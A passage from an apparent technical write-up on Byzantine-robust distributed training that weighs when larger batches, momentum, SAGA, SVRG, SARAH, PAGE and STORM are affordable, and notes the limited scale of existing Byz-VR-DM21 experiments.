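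No comparable results exist for training under attack. Byz-VR-DM21 did well on ResNet-20, but the largest of these GPT-2 models has about 3,000 times as many parameters.

### When each method is affordable

Cost and the evidence from neural networks suggest different methods for different systems.

- Larger batches suit data centres whose processors have spare capacity, as long as training still gets enough updates. They are also the simplest choice for phones, which can often afford to use all their local examples.
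- Momentum is affordable wherever workers take part in most rounds and can store one more vector. It is the natural default for neural networks, since most training already uses it.
- SAGA suits linear models and small networks with small, fixed datasets. An operator can check by multiplying 4md bytes by the number of workers that share a machine.
- SVRG suits models whose parameters move slowly between full passes. An operator can measure the variance ratio on a few honest workers and should prefer larger batches if it is above 1/3.
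- SARAH and PAGE need workers that can all compute a full gradient at the same time. They pay off most on convex problems where the operator wants a very accurate solution.
- STORM suits streaming data if workers take part in consecutive rounds and can afford two gradients per example. For neural networks, it should first beat momentum with batches twice as large, a comparison missing from the Byz-VR-DM21 experiments.
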